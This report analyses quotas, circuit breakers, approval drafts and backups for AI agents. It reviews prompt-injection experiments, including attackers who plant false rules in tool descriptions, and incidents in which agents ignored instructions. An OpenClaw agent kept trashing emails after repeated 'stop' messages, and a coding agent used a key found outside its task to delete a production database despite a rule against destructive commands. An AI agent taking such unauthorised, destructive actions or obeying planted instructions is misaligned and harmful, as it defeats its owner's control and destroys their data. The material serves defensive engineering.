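| Controls in force | Telecom: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Limits on single calls from the request | 17.2% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
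| Plus totals from the request | 14.7% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| Plus the list of allowed tools | 6.4% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Plus thresholds from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

On the telecom tasks, the thresholds prevented no further attacks, although agents completed slightly more work with them. On AgentDyn, they stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had got past every other defence, but this accounts for only 4.5 of the 52.3 percentage points by which the whole system reduced successful attacks. The share of tasks completed also fell, by 6.3 points under attack and from 70.0 to 63.3 percent with no attack. The margin of error on the 63.3 percent figure is about 12 points either way.

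Totals taken from the user's request had a larger effect on AgentDyn, where they cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 22.4 to 9.1 percent. These totals are also counts, but they are based on what the user asked for instead of what agents usually do. If the user asks for one email, a second is suspicious even if 95 percent of similar tasks involve four or fewer. This favours capping the total per task wherever the request is specific enough to supply the cap.

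The table doesn't show how many attacks the thresholds would stop on their own. Du and colleagues added them after the other controls and never ran them alone, so the thresholds could stop only the attacks that the other controls had missed. If the thresholds had come first, they might have stopped many of the attacks attributed in the table to the limits on single calls. In AgentDyn, attacked runs involved more tool calls, changes and text than runs of the same tasks without attacks, so the thresholds had something to detect. But an attack that needs only one extra email barely changes these counts, and the thresholds would probably miss it.

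The 4.5 points are also hard to apply to a quota because, when a threshold stops a call, the agent gets both a pause and a reminder of the user's request, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. A different defence, which repeats the request or a reminder of it after tool results, cut successful attacks on AgentDyn only from 53.7 to 46.2 percent. A reminder may work better when it comes just as the agent is about to do something unusual. A 429 response contains no reminder, so a company that copied the thresholds into an ordinary gateway might get less benefit.

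The evidence on runaway agents comes from a small test with no attacker, in which Du and colleagues gave agents 12 web tasks where the requested page was missing. Without a defence, agents did something unsafe in 10 runs, mostly by trying web addresses that the user hadn't asked them to visit. With RATION, none did, and the result was the same in a companion test with 429 responses. They attribute this to the running totals, which is plausible for an agent that keeps trying new addresses. But they tested only the whole system here, so the list of allowed tools or the limits from the request may have contributed.

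### Which percentile to use

The exact percentile made little difference. With the thresholds at the 80th percentile, the 95th and the highest value seen, attacks on AgentDyn succeeded in 1.1, 1.4 and 1.0 percent of runs. On the telecom tasks, the figures were 6.8, 6.4 and 6.4 percent. A company may not be able to conclude from this that any percentile will do.

The experiment was too small to support that. The margins of error imply about 20 user requests in each of AgentDyn's three areas. Du and colleagues tested each fifth of the requests with thresholds set from the other four fifths, so each set of thresholds came from about 16 requests spread over four or five categories. In a category with four past runs, the 80th percentile, the 95th percentile and the maximum are the same number. Unless each request had several past runs, many of the thresholds in the comparison must have been identical.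 On the telecom tasks, the thresholds hadn't reduced attacks, so changing them could make little difference.

The source of the past runs mattered more than the percentile. A company that has just deployed its agents has no past runs, so Du and colleagues also generated user requests with GPT-5.4 and set the policies from runs on those requests. The share of successful attacks changed by less than one percentage point on every benchmark. But when there was no attack, the share of tasks that agents completed fell from 80 to 48 percent on ASB and from 63 to 53 percent on AgentDyn. The runs on generated requests supplied the lists of allowed tools as well as the thresholds, and a missing tool blocks work more completely than a low threshold does. Still, a company that sets quotas from generated requests should expect its agents to hit those quotas during real work.

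### Attackers who knew about RATION

A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can study the defence and try again. Du and colleagues therefore gave automated attackers a description of RATION and let them refine their hidden instructions over up to 200 runs of each telecom task. The two methods that learned from earlier attempts succeeded in 12.0 and 15.7 percent of cases, while the benchmark's original attacks succeeded in 6.4 percent.

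In every one of these successes, the attacker changed a tool's description, the text an agent reads to learn what the tool does and how to use it. In one task, a user asked how much was owed on an internet bill. The attacker had added a false rule to the billing tool's description to round the amount up to the next ten dollars. The agent looked up the right customer and received the correct figure of $75.89, but told the user $80.00.

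The agent made the same call as in normal work, and made it only once, so no limit on the number of calls could have prevented the wrong answer. RATION's designers assumed that nobody had tampered with tool descriptions, so they did not intend it to stop this attack. When they restored the original descriptions before each run and let the attackers start again, both methods succeeded in only 1.2 percent of cases. A company can take the same precaution by keeping approved copies of the descriptions that its MCP servers supply and rejecting unreviewed changes.

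The attackers had an easier way in than staying under the thresholds, so their successes are weak evidence of how hard the thresholds are to evade. The 1.2 percent is also for the complete system, which includes a rule about who may receive an email. An attacker facing only a limit on the number of calls wouldn't have to get past that rule.

### From a task's total to a department's quota

Unlike a department's token bucket, RATION counts calls within one task and takes no account of time. Suppose a sales task has a threshold of 10 calls, and the department's agents do 300 tasks a day. They can make 3,000 calls a day without triggering a prompt. If the same fault affects all 300 tasks but doesn't add calls, RATION's thresholds won't detect it, but a bucket or a daily cap still limits the total number of calls.

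The bucket has the opposite weakness. An injected instruction that adds six calls to a ten-call task makes that task 60 percent longer, which a threshold can detect. If the department makes 600 calls an hour, the same six calls raise its total by 1 percent, far less than the total varies from hour to hour. A method that detects attacks within single tasks therefore may not detect them in a department's total.

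The experiment also tested one policy for a whole area of work, such as all the GitHub tasks, instead of one for each category. This was the closest it came to a limit by department. Successful attacks rose from 1.4 to 2.1 percent on AgentDyn and from 6.4 to 7.5 percent on the telecom tasks. The increases were small, which suggests that a company could start with one per-task limit for each department and divide it by type of task later. However, the experiment still applied the limits to each task separately and did not test a limit shared between users.

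A percentile threshold also disrupts normal work more as a department's quota than it does in RATION. In RATION, a normal task that exceeds the threshold prompts a question and can carry on, but an empty bucket refuses the call. Suppose TechCorp sets Customer Success's hourly email limit at the 95th percentile of past hours. One normal hour in twenty would exceed that limit, or about one hour in every two ten-hour working days. Those hours would probably cluster at the end of a quarter, when delays do the most harm.

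An hourly limit based on the maximum would avoid most of these refusals, but neither choice takes account of what a wrong call costs.

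## An accounting agent that made 15,000 paid calls in under an hour

In 2026, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour, running up about $50,000 in cloud charges. No attacker was involved. Every wrong call had a price, whereas for most mistakes a company can only guess what one wrong call costs.

The case comes from the September edition of *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultants. The March edition, which has the same title, doesn't include it. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) summarises the case in one sentence, giving the number of calls, how long they took and the bill, and adding that the loop disrupted active business transactions. It doesn't explain what started or ended the loop.

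Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives a cause, which it credits to Mandiant's report. In this account, a global financial-services company had assigned the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger and let it read and change the billing databases directly. The agent found a corrupted null value, a field that should have been marked as empty. The formatting tool it called to handle the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record by brute force. Help Net Security mentions none of this, so the cause is less well supported than the bill.

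Churchill, whose firm runs its own agents, blames the disruption on the agent's write access. That is plausible, but the loop could also have overloaded a database that other programs needed. A quota would have relieved an overloaded database by slowing the agent, but a few dozen wrong entries in a live ledger could do serious damage however slowly the agent made them.

### What a bucket would have saved

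Dividing $50,000 by 15,000 calls gives an average of $3.33 a call, which is expensive but not unheard of. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a case in which someone with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours. The victim's bill was nearly $1 million, or just under $2 a call.

Suppose the accounting agent's calls had gone through a token bucket with a capacity of 60 and a refill rate of 10 a minute. The table compares the most the agent could have spent under that limit with the cost of the same loop running without a limit at 15,000 calls an hour.

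| Time until the agent stops | Calls without a quota | Cost | Most calls with the bucket | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2,500 | $8,300 | 160 | $530 |
| 1 hour | 15,000 | $50,000 | 660 | $2,200 |
| 24 hours | 360,000 | $1,200,000 | 14,460 | $48,200 |
| 60 hours | 900,000 | $3,000,000 | 36,060 | $120,200 |

In the first hour, the bucket would have cut the bill by about 96 percent. After that, the agent could have kept spending $2,000 an hour until someone stopped it, reaching the original $50,000 after about 25 hours. The last row covers a weekend, from 19:00 on Friday to 07:00 on Monday.

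The table assumes that every call costs the same, which is often wrong for calls to a language model. The model processes the whole conversation again at each turn, so later turns cost more. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* quotes an OWASP illustration in which a turn costs about $0.001 at the start and $0.50 by the hundredth. If the cost rises steadily, those 100 turns cost about $25 in total. Because later turns cost more, a gateway should take more tokens from the bucket for them.

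A bigger uncertainty is what the agent was paying for, because neither Help Net Security nor Churchill identifies the service behind the expensive calls. If they were calls to a language model, a gateway that counts only tool calls wouldn't have counted them, though it could still have slowed the loop by delaying the agent's tool calls. For example, if each attempt to repair the record took ten model calls and one call to the ledger, the bucket would have allowed 660 attempts in the first hour, and the 6,600 model calls would have cost about $22,000. This assumes the agent makes no model calls while it waits for a token. A company therefore needs a limit on model calls as well, like the spending caps in PayPal's gateway.

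### How long a loop can run unnoticed

Many companies rely on spending alerts to catch a looping agent, but those alerts depend on billing data, which can be slow to update. According to InfoQ (2026), AWS's activity log records a call within minutes, while its cost appears in the billing data a day later. With the example bucket, an agent could therefore spend up to $48,200 before a spending alert arrived. If an alert based on the number of calls led someone to stop the agent within ten minutes, the loss would be at most $530.

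The stop time can also be much longer than a weekend. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* describes a theft from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Attackers with a stolen key used $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice, partly because its own experiments often use many credits and hit odd rate limits. It had received the credits for free, so it got no bill that might have alerted it, and it had no way to set a spending limit on a key.

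Attackers, rather than a runaway agent, caused this spending, but a loop could have gone unnoticed in the same traffic. The attackers spent about $1,200 an hour on average, and the example bucket allows $2,000, so it might never have refused a call.

### The $1.6 million weekend

Some loops run too slowly for a rate limit to stop them. daily.dev's *The $1.6 Million Weekend* summarises a case in which a company opened its AI contract-review service to agents over MCP. One agent, stuck in a retry loop, had the service process the same document 1,000 times over a weekend, at a cost of $1.6 million. The summary doesn't name the company, and the figures imply a price of $1,600 per review, which seems extremely high for an automated service.

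According to the summary, traditional gateways fail here because they check each request in isolation and can't detect retry loops or rising costs. On the stated figures, a rate limit would have done little. A thousand reviews in 60 hours is one every 3.6 minutes, so the sales agents' email bucket, which regains a token every 30 seconds, would have allowed them all. Even a bucket with a capacity of five that regains one token an hour would have allowed 65 reviews, costing $104,000.

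The answer changes if each review involved many smaller paid calls. If each call cost $1.60, the agent would have caused a million of them, at about 4.6 a second. That is slightly faster than the accounting agent's average of at least 4.2. A bucket that refilled at 10 a minute would have refused over 96 percent of those calls and reduced the bill to about $58,000. A loop that lasts all weekend may be slow at one point in the system and fast at another, so a company should put the limit where the expensive calls are made.

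A token bucket tracks only how many tokens earlier calls used, so it can't distinguish the four-hundredth review of one contract from the first review of a new one.

### Stopping after a fixed amount

A token bucket only slows an agent stuck in a loop. To end the loop, the company needs a control that stops the agent and keeps it from resuming on its own.

The simplest is a total cap. Churchill recommends checking a cumulative budget before each paid action and, if the next one would exceed it, halting the agent and alerting a person. Suppose the accounting agent may spend $100 on any one ledger record. Before each call, the gateway does the following:

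1. It estimates the cost of the call.
2. It adds the estimate to what the agent has already spent on that record, including the estimated cost of any calls still in progress.
3. If the total is $100 or less, it reserves the money and passes the call on. Otherwise it refuses the call and halts the agent.
4. When the call finishes, it replaces the estimate with the actual cost.

At $3.33 a call, the agent would have made 30 calls before stopping, which would have taken about seven seconds.

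A cap protects against this only if the system enforces it before the money is spent. Morales reports in Tom's Hardware that an attacker with a leaked key made 60,000 requests and left a Google Cloud customer with an $18,000 bill, despite a spending cap of $1,400. A company should test its own cap by setting it to a small amount and deliberately running paid calls in a loop.

### Recognising repeated calls

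A cap has to leave room for the longest legitimate task, so a loop can waste a lot of money before reaching it. The gateway can often stop the loop sooner by looking for repetition:

1. It reduces each call to a short fingerprint, made from the function's name and the arguments that identify the record or document. It leaves out anything that changes every time, such as the time of the request.
2. It stores the fingerprint along with the result of the call.
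3. When another call has the same fingerprint and produces the same result or another failure, it adds one to a count.
4. When five such calls have gone through, it refuses the sixth and halts the agent.

In the contract case, this would have ended the loop after 18 minutes and five reviews, at a cost of $8,000. The count should be kept per document rather than per agent session, because a retry may start a new session, which would reset it.

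The accounting agent was probably trying a different correction each time, so a fingerprint of the entire call would have changed with every attempt, while a fingerprint of only the function and the record number would have stayed the same. Fingerprinting can also halt an agent that repeats a call for a good reason, such as checking every minute whether a long report is ready. The gateway can exempt cheap status checks like this one from the fingerprint rule and limit them only with the ordinary bucket.

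An agent can get stuck in a loop without repeating a call. SC Media describes a simulation by Forcepoint, a security company, in which a research agent consulted a source that an attacker had poisoned. Each answer contained more "related topics" to look up, so the agent always had another call to make. It made 500 calls, at a simulated cost of $10, and stopped only because Forcepoint had capped the demonstration. A repeated-call detector would probably have missed this loop, because a call about a new topic has a new fingerprint.

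The agent made one call and spent $0.02 when it had a call budget, a circuit breaker, and a limit on how many layers of follow-up it could pursue. Forcepoint's result doesn't show which of these protections was responsible, and an agent that stops after one call may not have finished any useful research.

The March edition of Mandiant's report recommends watching for illogical sequences of tool calls, such as a database query followed immediately by a call to an outside service. It also recommends alerts for sudden changes in the ratio of text a model receives to text it produces. Both signals are less exact than counting repeats, so they are probably better for prompting a person to look at an agent than for halting it automatically.

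### A circuit breaker that waits for a person

An electrical circuit breaker cuts the power when the current is too high and leaves it off until someone resets the switch. The software version cuts off an agent's calls. At a gateway, it could work like this:

1. The breaker trips if the agent reaches its total cap, repeats a call too often, or has 100 calls refused by its bucket.
2. The gateway records that the breaker has tripped, and keeps the record outside the agent so that a restart doesn't clear it.
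3. It refuses all further calls from the agent, including calls to the language model, and deletes any that are waiting in a queue.
4. It alerts a named person and supplies the agent's recent calls.
5. That person finds the cause, corrects it and resets the breaker.

The refusal count alone would have been enough to catch the accounting agent. At 250 calls a minute, the agent would have emptied the example bucket in 15 seconds and reached 100 refusals 25 seconds later. By then, 66 calls would have gone through, costing about $220. Catching the contract loop would have required one of the other triggers, because a bucket of this size would never have refused its calls.

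Many software circuit breakers reset themselves by letting a test call through after a set time and resuming traffic if it succeeds. This makes sense when a failed server may recover by itself, but a corrupted ledger record won't repair itself. The test call may also succeed while the agent is still stuck, because the service it calls is working normally. Suppose a breaker trips after 20 calls and resets after five minutes. Over a 60-hour weekend, it would let the accounting agent make about 14,400 calls, costing $48,000, while a breaker that only a person can reset would allow 20 calls, costing $67.

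But a false alarm on Friday evening can leave the agent idle until Monday. The company can reduce this downtime by having the breaker stop work only on the corrupted record, which the agent sets aside for a person while it continues with the rest of the ledger. If the same fault affects many records, the agent could spend $100 on each, so the breaker should stop the agent altogether after, say, the tenth. This limits the company's loss from the loop to $1,000.

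That figure covers only the paid calls. Stopping an agent doesn't undo its work, so somebody also has to check what it changed in the ledger before resetting the breaker. Churchill would let the agent only propose corrections, and a person or a second check would then apply them, so even a long loop couldn't alter the live accounts.

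## Agents that deleted an inbox and a production database

A rule that an agent may only propose changes protects a company if something other than the agent enforces it. In February 2026, an email agent deleted hundreds of messages even though its owner had told it to suggest deletions and wait. Two months later, a coding agent made a single call that deleted the production database a company's customers were using.

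### The inbox

The inbox belonged to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini at home. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was already archiving old email from some of her accounts when she asked it to check one more account. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026).

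The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the conversation outgrew what the model could process at once, so OpenClaw compacted the conversation, replacing its earlier messages with a shorter summary. Yue says her instruction got lost in the process.

Willison's transcript of Yue's screenshots shows the agent searching the inbox with a limit of 20 messages and planning to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told the agent to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed every process the agent was using.

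Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces an exchange in which the agent wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". That count may be very inaccurate because it comes from a language model describing its own work. People can usually retrieve archived and trashed mail, but Hindustan Times doesn't report whether Yue got hers back. Fortune (2026) and Krebs on Security (2026) also covered the incident, relying on her posts. The whole story therefore depends on Yue's account, though she had little reason to invent one that embarrassed her.

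### The database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and tracking vehicles. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how the agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's data. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

In Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system that PocketOS uses for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway. It found the access key it needed in a file unrelated to its task and deleted the production volume with a single request. Crane says this took nine seconds.

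In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the key on the user's machine and used it in one call to delete a production volume. The key gave access to everything in the account. Crane's post is the only source for the nine-second figure, the nature of the task, and the claim that PocketOS had created the key just to manage web domains. Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a key on Railway produced one with more access than the work required.

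Crane and Railway differ about the backups. Crane found that the volume's backups had disappeared with it, and restored the system from a copy three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, and that it has since recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. PocketOS apparently lost no data permanently, but more than 30 hours after the deletion Crane still didn't know whether the data could be recovered.

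### One bucket for both agents

If each agent's deletions had gone through a bucket with a capacity of 10 and a refill rate of one a minute, at most 15 of its calls would have passed in five minutes.

A reasonable guess is that Yue's agent deleted emails for five minutes before she stopped it. The deletions had presumably begun before her first question, her last message came three minutes after that question, and she then had to reach the computer. The screenshots don't show the agent's speed, but one email a second would come to 300 in five minutes, which fits "hundreds".

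| What happens | Lost without the bucket | Most lost with the bucket |
|---|---|---|
| One message per call, stopped after 5 minutes | 300 messages | 15 messages |
| One message per call, stopped after 8 hours | 28,800 messages, or the whole inbox | 490 messages |
| 20 messages per call, stopped after 5 minutes | 6,000 messages, or the whole inbox | 300 messages |
| One call deletes a database | The database | The database |

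In the first row, the bucket reduces the damage from a ruined inbox to a nuisance. It also gives the owner time to stop the agent, since taking ten minutes instead of five means losing only five more messages. The bucket cannot help in the last row, because the call uses one token and leaves nine. By the tolerable-harm formula, the only safe quota for that call is zero.

The second row shows what happens when nobody is alerted. Yue noticed within minutes because she was following the agent's messages. If the agent had run overnight, the bucket would still have let through 490 deletions, so the losses would again have been in the hundreds. An alert on the first refused call would have come about ten seconds after the first deletion. A circuit breaker that trips after 100 refusals would have halted the agent in just under two minutes, with 11 messages deleted and no need for anyone to intervene.

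An alert is of little use if the person who receives it can't stop the agent. Yue knew what was happening but couldn't stop it, because her messages went to the model, which kept issuing commands. Zhu and colleagues require that revoking an agent's credential in OpenPort take effect immediately for every kind of request. A button on Yue's phone that revoked the credential this way would have worked however the model interpreted her messages.

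In the third row, the bucket counts calls when it should count messages. The agent searched with a limit of 20 messages, so if a single call could trash each batch, 15 calls would cover 300 messages. This depends on the software between the agent and the mailbox. *What the AI Inbox Cleanup Posts Aren't Telling You* (2026), one user's account of trying several set-ups, describes a standard Gmail connector that handled one email at a time. Clearing 2,000 emails would have taken about 4,000 calls, and the attempt hit a usage limit after 20 minutes. The same user nearly lost a real letter when a bulk call they had never authorised trashed mail by sender.

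The bucket should therefore take one token per message. A call to delete 20 messages would then always be refused, because the bucket holds only 10 tokens, and the agent would have to delete them in smaller groups. A legitimate clean-up of 2,000 messages would take 33 hours, so a company that wants its agents to do such work would need to lift the quota once somebody has approved the list of messages to delete.

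These calculations also assume that the calls pass through the bucket. Yue's agent ran commands on her own computer, and the PocketOS agent sent its request straight to Railway with a key it had found on disk, so a gateway would not have limited either agent. A gateway works only if it holds the keys to the business software and the agent's computer has none.

### Withholding the permission

Neither task needed permission to delete anything, at least at first. Yue had asked for suggestions, which an agent can make with read-only access to the mailbox. Gmail grants permission to read mail separately from permission to change it, so she could have added the second after seeing the plan. Separate permissions are less convenient than one login that does everything, particularly as her agent was also archiving mail in other accounts, but the read-only limit would have stayed in force after compaction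 dropped her instruction.

PocketOS could also have limited its key. Abdelwahab lists three kinds of Railway key, which cover an account, a workspace or a project, and a project key can be limited to one environment, such as staging. With a staging key, the request to delete the production volume would have failed. These limits restrict where a key works but, as Abdelwahab describes them, not what it can do there, so a key for managing web domains in production might still be able to delete the production database. Crane wants customers to be able to restrict keys to particular operations, and customers on Railway's forum wanted the same. Railway does offer finer permissions when an outside app logs in on a user's behalf.

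Both owners were relying on written rules. The PocketOS agent had a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and quoted it in what Crane calls a written confession. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it's true. But it does suggest that the agent had the rule and made the call anyway. To prevent a repeat, OpenClaw saved a new rule to its memory file requiring it to show its plan and get approval before acting. A rule in a file is less likely to be lost than one in a long conversation, but the model still has to follow it.

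### Drafts that a person approves

Some agents do need to delete things. OpenPort's drafts move Yue's instruction out of the conversation and into the gateway. For a risky change, the process works like this:

1. The agent asks what the change would affect. The gateway works out a summary and returns it with a code calculated from the request and the summary together.
2. The agent requests the change and includes the code. If the agent has the necessary permission, the gateway saves a draft, and the data stays as it was.
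3. A person reads the draft and approves or rejects it, using a login that the agent doesn't have.
4. After approval, the gateway makes the change. The code ties it to the summary, so the agent can't show the reviewer one request and run another.
5. If the agent sends the same request again under the same identifier, the gateway returns the earlier result without repeating the change.

To handle slow approvals, the gateway can optionally record the state of the data when the agent asks for the summary and check it again before making the change. If the data has changed, the gateway refuses the change and the agent has to ask again. This matters for a draft that waits overnight, because a volume that was empty on Thursday evening may hold a customer's data by Friday.

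With drafts, Yue would have seen a list of several hundred messages and could have rejected it from her phone. At PocketOS, the outcome would have depended on the summary. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If the summary had read "production database, in use, backups included", any reviewer would have stopped the deletion. If it had shown only the volume's identifier, a string of letters and digits, the reviewer might have made the same guess as the agent. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong risk label or an incomplete summary weakens the protection. Whoever connects the software to the gateway has to write both the label and the summary.

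People usually object to approvals because they take too long. At 30 seconds each, checking the 380 emails TechCorp's Customer Success department had on its busiest day would take more than three hours. The user who tried several ways of cleaning up an inbox found that even the version that worked left a couple of hundred emails to sort by hand, so most of the work still fell to the user.

Approvals are worthless if reviewers rush through them. Yue blamed overconfidence after weeks of success with the test inbox, and a reviewer who has approved 500 good drafts in a row can become overconfident in the same way. Zhu and colleagues tested OpenPort's software, including the approval of drafts, but not whether people read what they approve.

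Railway's own agent may have had this problem. Abdelwahab says it stages every destructive operation for the user to review. But johanstivenrengifo reports in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that the agent, when asked to look into a connection error, deleted a database and the disk holding its data. Nobody has verified the report, and it doesn't mention a review. If it is accurate, either the agent skipped the review or the customer approved a change without realising what it would delete.

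Approvals therefore work best when they are rare. A company could let an agent delete up to ten messages freely and require approval for more, so that reaching the limit prompts a request for approval instead of only slowing the agent. Yue would have lost at most ten messages before seeing the list. Even the first deletion of a database should need approval, and since few companies delete one more than a handful of times a year, the reviewer can spend ten minutes on it. Crane suggests making the person type the volume's name or confirm by text message, so that an agent can't complete the step itself.

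OpenPort also lets an operator allow named functions to run without approval for a limited time. During that time, the agent must still give a reason for high-risk changes. Because the agent writes the reason itself, this requirement is more useful as a record than as a safeguard.

### Delaying the deletion

Delaying a deletion can make it safe even if nobody reviews it. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway waited 48 hours to delete a volume if the customer made the request through its website, but not if the request came through its API. Eleven days before the incident, another customer lost a volume through the same API function and asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

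A week after the incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that API deletions now also wait 48 hours. According to Abdelwahab, the same delay applies to the backups. It gives people two days to reverse the harm from a single call, which the bucket couldn't limit. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so he would have had enough time to stop the deletion.

Some owners would take longer to notice. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 16:00 on a Friday, the 48 hours run out on Sunday afternoon, 17 hours before anyone is back at work. Scheduling a deletion should therefore trigger a message to someone on duty.

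The delay also annoys people who do want to delete a volume. In August, a customer complained in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that every attempt to delete an unwanted volume reported success, but the volume was still there. Railway's support bot explained that one of the attempts had worked, that the volume would disappear when the 48 hours were up, and that nobody could shorten the wait. The fixed wait is worth keeping, because an agent told to clear out old storage might notice that a volume was still there and look for a way to finish the job, and a function that skipped the wait would let it do so.

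### Keeping the backups somewhere else

A delay doesn't help if the owner discovers the loss too late, or if the agent overwrites the data instead of deleting it. In those cases, only a backup the agent can't reach can restore the data. Crane's main complaint was that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so one call could delete both.

Moving the backups to another Railway project wouldn't have been enough, because the agent's key covered every project in the account. The backups need to be in an account whose key isn't on the agent's computer, ideally with a different company. After reading Crane's post, one customer in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, added a separate backup in addition to Railway's standard ones.

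A company whose database is deleted can lose, at most, the data added since its last separately stored backup. PocketOS's was three months old, so the rental firms were missing three months of reservations until Railway recovered them. A nightly backup would have limited the loss to a day's bookings, provided someone had checked that it could be restored.

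## The theft of Salesforce data through the Drift integration

A backup can restore data that an agent has deleted, but it can't undo the copying of data. In August 2025, attackers copied customer records from the Salesforce accounts of companies that used Drift, a chat agent for websites. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

Drift belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Drift connected to customers' Salesforce accounts and held a credential for each one. (These credentials are usually called OAuth tokens and are unrelated to the tokens in a bucket.) According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the credentials.

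The attackers used those credentials to send their own requests to Salesforce. Unlike the attackers in the prompt-injection experiments, they did not need to trick a language model, so a model that resisted every malicious instruction would not have stopped them. Drift counts as a compromised agent only because the attackers controlled its credentials.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of the campaign, which ran from at least 8 to 18 August. Google found no flaw in Salesforce itself. The attackers used valid credentials, so Salesforce answered their requests as if Drift had sent them.

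### Five days in Cloudflare's account

Cloudflare (2025) was one of the victims and published a timeline of what the attacker did in its Salesforce account. All times are UTC.

| Time in August 2025 | What the attacker did |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | Logged in and listed the types of record in the account |
| 13th, 19:33 | Looked up how support cases are structured, then ran a broad query on them |
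| 14th, 00:17 | Counted the accounts, contacts and users |
| 14th, 04:34 | Requested up to 5,000 records about the staff working on cases |
| 14th, 11:09 | Confirmed that this was the live system, looked up 20 users and requested the API limits |
| 16th, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| 17th, 11:11:55 | Counted them again, from a new network address |
| 17th, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | Exported the cases in one bulk job |
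| 17th, 11:15:42 | Deleted the job to hide it |

The export took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. It contained the text of Cloudflare's support cases and customers' contact details, but no attachments. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from logs that the attacker hadn't managed to delete.

Cloudflare thinks the attacker requested the API limits to learn how much it could do without being detected, but the attacker may only have wanted to know whether the export would fit within them. Any program with access can get these limits from Salesforce's Limits endpoint, according to the *Limits* documentation. A quota at a company's own gateway wouldn't appear there, though a thief who exceeded it would find out from the 429 response.

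The timeline lists 15 requests before the export, spread over four and a half days, with no more than four in any minute. If they had gone through the sales agents' 20-token email bucket, the bucket would never have dropped below 16 tokens. Even several times as many requests would have passed without a refusal.

The kinds of requests were much more suspicious than how many there were. A chat product for website visitors has no obvious need to count a company's users or look up its API limits. An alert on either request would have come more than three days before the export, leaving plenty of time to disable a credential.

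### Requests that never reached a gateway

The attacker sent requests directly to Salesforce from rented servers. Even if Cloudflare had sent all its agents' calls through a gateway with a bucket for every department and tool, the gateway would not have counted the attacker's requests.

The PocketOS agent found its key on its user's computer, but Drift's credentials were on Salesloft's systems, which also sent Drift's legitimate requests. A company that fully controls the agents it runs can therefore still have no control over the calls of an agent it rents.

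A company can give the outside product a credential for the gateway instead of one for Salesforce. The gateway keeps the Salesforce credential and applies a quota to the product's calls, as it does to any department's. Someone who steals the product's credential is then subject to the quota, and the company can cut the thief off without waiting for the vendor. This works only if the product lets customers choose where it sends its requests. Otherwise, Salesforce's own daily allowance is the only limit on the number of calls.

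Larsen and colleagues found that the attackers had also taken credentials for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised Drift's customers to treat every credential stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. A company that relies on separate token buckets for Salesforce and email should check which outside products can reach both.

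### How many records fit into a call

A quota that counts calls does little to limit data theft, even if every request goes through the gateway, because one call can return many records. According to Salesforce's *Query Options Header*, a reply to a query can contain 2,000 records, which is both the default and the maximum. Nested records count towards this limit, so a caller can't get more by asking for each customer's contacts along with the customer.

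The example quota for TechCorp's finance department allowed a burst of 30 Salesforce read queries and refilled at 120 queries an hour. At 2,000 records per query, the refill exposes 240,000 records an hour, and a bucket that starts full exposes another 60,000 in the first hour.

Salesforce may return fewer records per reply when they are large or complex, according to its *Change the Batch Size in Queries*, and a support case with a long exchange of messages may well be both. At 200 records a reply, the smallest size a caller can ask for, the thief would still get 24,000 records an hour. Each of the thief's calls would use one token, the same as an honest agent's call to look up one invoice.

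Bulk exports make the mismatch between calls and records far worse. A program starts an export job, checks periodically whether it has finished, and downloads the results. Under Salesforce's *Limits* for its original Bulk API, each of those web requests counts as one call. Suppose the export from Cloudflare took one request to start, about 20 checks at ten-second intervals, and five downloads. Those roughly 26 requests would easily fit into the finance department's bucket. Cloudflare hasn't published the number of cases, but if there were a million, the export would have averaged nearly 40,000 cases per call.

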